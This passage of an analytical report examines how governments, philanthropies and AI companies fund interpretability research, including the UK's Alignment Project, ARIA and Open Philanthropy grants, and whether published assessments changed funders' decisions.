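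Yonatan Kahn's project at the University of Toronto comes closest. He plans to generate physics data whose underlying structure he knows in advance, partly to find out whether a model trained on it learns that structure. Interpretability researchers could check their explanations against data like this. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will estimate failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect. Such estimates are central to the fourth test of maturity, strength of assurance, but she plans to use the statistics of rare events, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

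A count of the interpretability awards would therefore depend heavily on which projects were classed as interpretability. For example, if 6 of the 60 projects were on interpretability and each received the average amount, together they would have received about £2.7 million.

### Other public money

Most of the public money that might seem relevant is for AI safety in general:

| Programme | Date | Amount | What it pays for | Before AISI's agenda of May 2025? |
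|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Announced in 2024 | £59 million | Category theory, formal verification and how AI fits into society | Yes |
| AISI's Systemic Safety Grants | Opened in October 2024 | Up to £200,000 each, for 20 projects | Making society more resilient to AI risks | Yes |
| AISI's Challenge Fund | Opened on 5 March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 a project | AI safety and security, including cyberattacks and misuse | Yes |
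| The Alignment Project | Launched on 30 July 2025 | Over £15 million, later £27 million | Alignment and control, with interpretability as one area | No |
| CIFAR's contribution to the Alignment Project | 19 February 2026 | $1 million | Game theory, statistics and physics | No |

Safeguarded AI is the largest, at about four times the Alignment Project's original size, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams that work on mathematical proof and related fields, so counting this as interpretability money would greatly exaggerate Britain's spending on the subject. AISI describes its two smaller programmes in *Grants* without mentioning interpretability or any of the assessments, and Brooks doesn't link the Canadian money to an assessment either.

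The White House's July 2025 action plan asked for a research programme on interpretability, but such a request doesn't itself allocate money. There is no prominent example of an interpretability programme that grew out of an assessment in Singapore, Japan or the EU's own budget, though general research grants there could include relevant projects.

The acknowledgements in recent papers show that public money reaches interpretability research without a dedicated programme. Matthew Finlayson, who co-wrote *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), has a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. His co-author Xiang Ren has funding from the same foundation and from the research agencies of the US military and intelligence services. The number of Ren's intelligence contract starts with 2022, which suggests that the contract predates all of the assessments.

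European governments also fund this research. Denmark's science ministry funds a project that supported *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a paper about describing a model's internal states in plain language. The private Novo Nordisk Foundation supported the paper too. The German research ministry and CIFAR's programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute helped fund *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), which examines how training affects a model's representations of flattery and similar biases.

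These papers are evidence that governments in at least four countries supported some interpretability research. They don't show how much each government spent on it, because researchers thank all their funders, including those whose grants are mainly for something else.

### Would the money have come anyway?

AISI wrote its agenda and launched the Alignment Project within three months of each other. Arranging a fund with nine other backers takes time, so AISI was probably planning it while writing the agenda. *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI's dated list of its posts, shows that it had set out its approach to technical solutions in March 2025 and explained its own work on white-box control in early July. The agenda and the fund look like results of the same decision about priorities, rather than one causing the other.

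The agenda could still have helped AISI persuade its partners, but the reasons they gave were more general. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that no single organisation would solve the hardest problems and that independent teams should test different approaches. Jack Clark of Anthropic did say it was urgent to improve our understanding of how AI systems work. But Anthropic's chief executive had published an essay on the subject three months earlier, so the company hardly needed an assessment to reach that view.

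When UK AISI introduced the fund to other researchers, it wrote that it had deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". This seems odd for interpretability, since AISI's Alignment Team had called mechanistic interpretability a popular route in May. AISI probably meant particular questions within the field. For three of its four interpretability problems, it lists questions on which it knew of no earlier work.

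The Report might have influenced the fund informally through Bengio, one of the fund's seven expert advisers. But he would have known the research even if he had not chaired the Report. None of the advisers' statements published by UK AISI mentions interpretability. Goldwasser and Lincoln both praise the search for provable guarantees, which is a different line of research.

He also founded LawZero, which received one of the grants, so his position creates an overlap like those among the assessments themselves. AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, but it doesn't say what part, if any, the advisers played.

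The White House probably didn't prompt the Alignment Project either. Transformer noted that the project came a week after the White House had called for similar funding, but nobody could have assembled the coalition in a week.

#### Private money came first

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $16.6 million in grants that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended in April 2022, two years before the Report's interim edition. Interpretability was one of the research directions, and the recipients included David Bau at Northeastern University and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. Ganguli now has Alignment Project money to study training, so a government that funds an interpretability researcher isn't necessarily funding interpretability.

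Open Philanthropy later gave Northeastern another $562,128 over two years for Bau's work on interpreting language models. It also recommended $737,000 for a group led by Atticus Geiger, as it describes in *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*. The group would do research, write free course materials on mechanistic interpretability, and run a mentorship programme. Grants like this increase the number of people who can later apply for public money, which makes it even harder to credit a result to one funder.

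In January 2025 the research group Timaeus received $1,557,000, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025). Timaeus uses singular learning theory to study how training data and a model's design determine its behaviour in new situations. This private funding came four months before the Alignment Team at AISI, a government body, named the same theory as one of its hopes.

These three later grants total about $2.9 million, less than the roughly $3.6 million that six average Alignment Project awards would be worth. Transformer, which Open Philanthropy also funds, estimated that Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The Alignment Project's first £15 million was worth about $20 million. So a government-led fund could make a real difference to academic research in this area, even though private donors began funding it earlier.

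Companies are harder to compare because they rarely publish what they spend on interpretability. But the three papers AISI cited as examples of new, resource-intensive techniques all came from Anthropic. Companies also supply some of the tools. An AI research platform from Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran several of the exploratory experiments for the paper by Finlayson, Ren and their colleagues, with human feedback.

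AI developers and philanthropists also run a joint AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, which they set up in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists studies of cyberattacks, dangerous uses of AI agents and interactions between models. Like most of the British programmes, the fund supports AI safety in general, and it was set up before the assessments.

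AISI's Challenge Fund asks applicants to propose research that wouldn't happen without the grant. That is a good test of whether a grant changes what researchers do, but not of whether an assessment changed what the funder did, because the funder could have planned to offer the grant anyway.

### Does immaturity argue for more money or less?

A funder who reads that interpretability tools rarely beat simpler methods could reasonably respond in either direction, as an invented example shows. Suppose the funder has £1 million to spend on finding hidden flaws in AI models, and two proposals to choose from:

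- Interpretability research has a 10% chance of producing a tool that catches 40 more flaws in every 100. The expected gain is 4 flaws.
- Better behavioural tests have an 80% chance of catching 3 more. The expected gain is 2.4 flaws.

Interpretability looks like the better investment before the funder reads the verdict. How the verdict should affect her decision depends on why the tools do badly. If she thinks the reason is that few people have worked on them, she may keep her 10% estimate and fund interpretability as planned. If she thinks many good teams have tried and failed, she might cut the estimate to 5%. The expected gain would then fall to 2 flaws, and she should pay for the behavioural tests instead.

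AISI gave the first kind of reason. It said interpretability for future models matters because current techniques may not work on them, and it offered to fund research into whether they will. At the launch, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, made a similar argument for alignment as a whole, calling it one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time".

The closest example of the second kind is Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders after a linear probe outperformed them. The team was deciding how to use its own time rather than awarding grants, and it moved effort to other interpretability work. It made the decision in March 2025, almost a year before the Report called the tools "rarely competitive".

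AISI and DeepMind both relied on technical results, and experts who can read the research don't need to wait for a summary of it. An assessment is more likely to influence a funder without that expertise, such as a science ministry that supports many fields. If the 2026 Singapore Consensus had such an effect, it might appear in grant conditions, such as a requirement that anyone proposing a new interpretability technique compare it with a linear probe and with a second AI model that reads the transcripts. AISI's list of interpretability problems sets no such condition, and the academic grants AISI still expects to offer would be a good place to add one.
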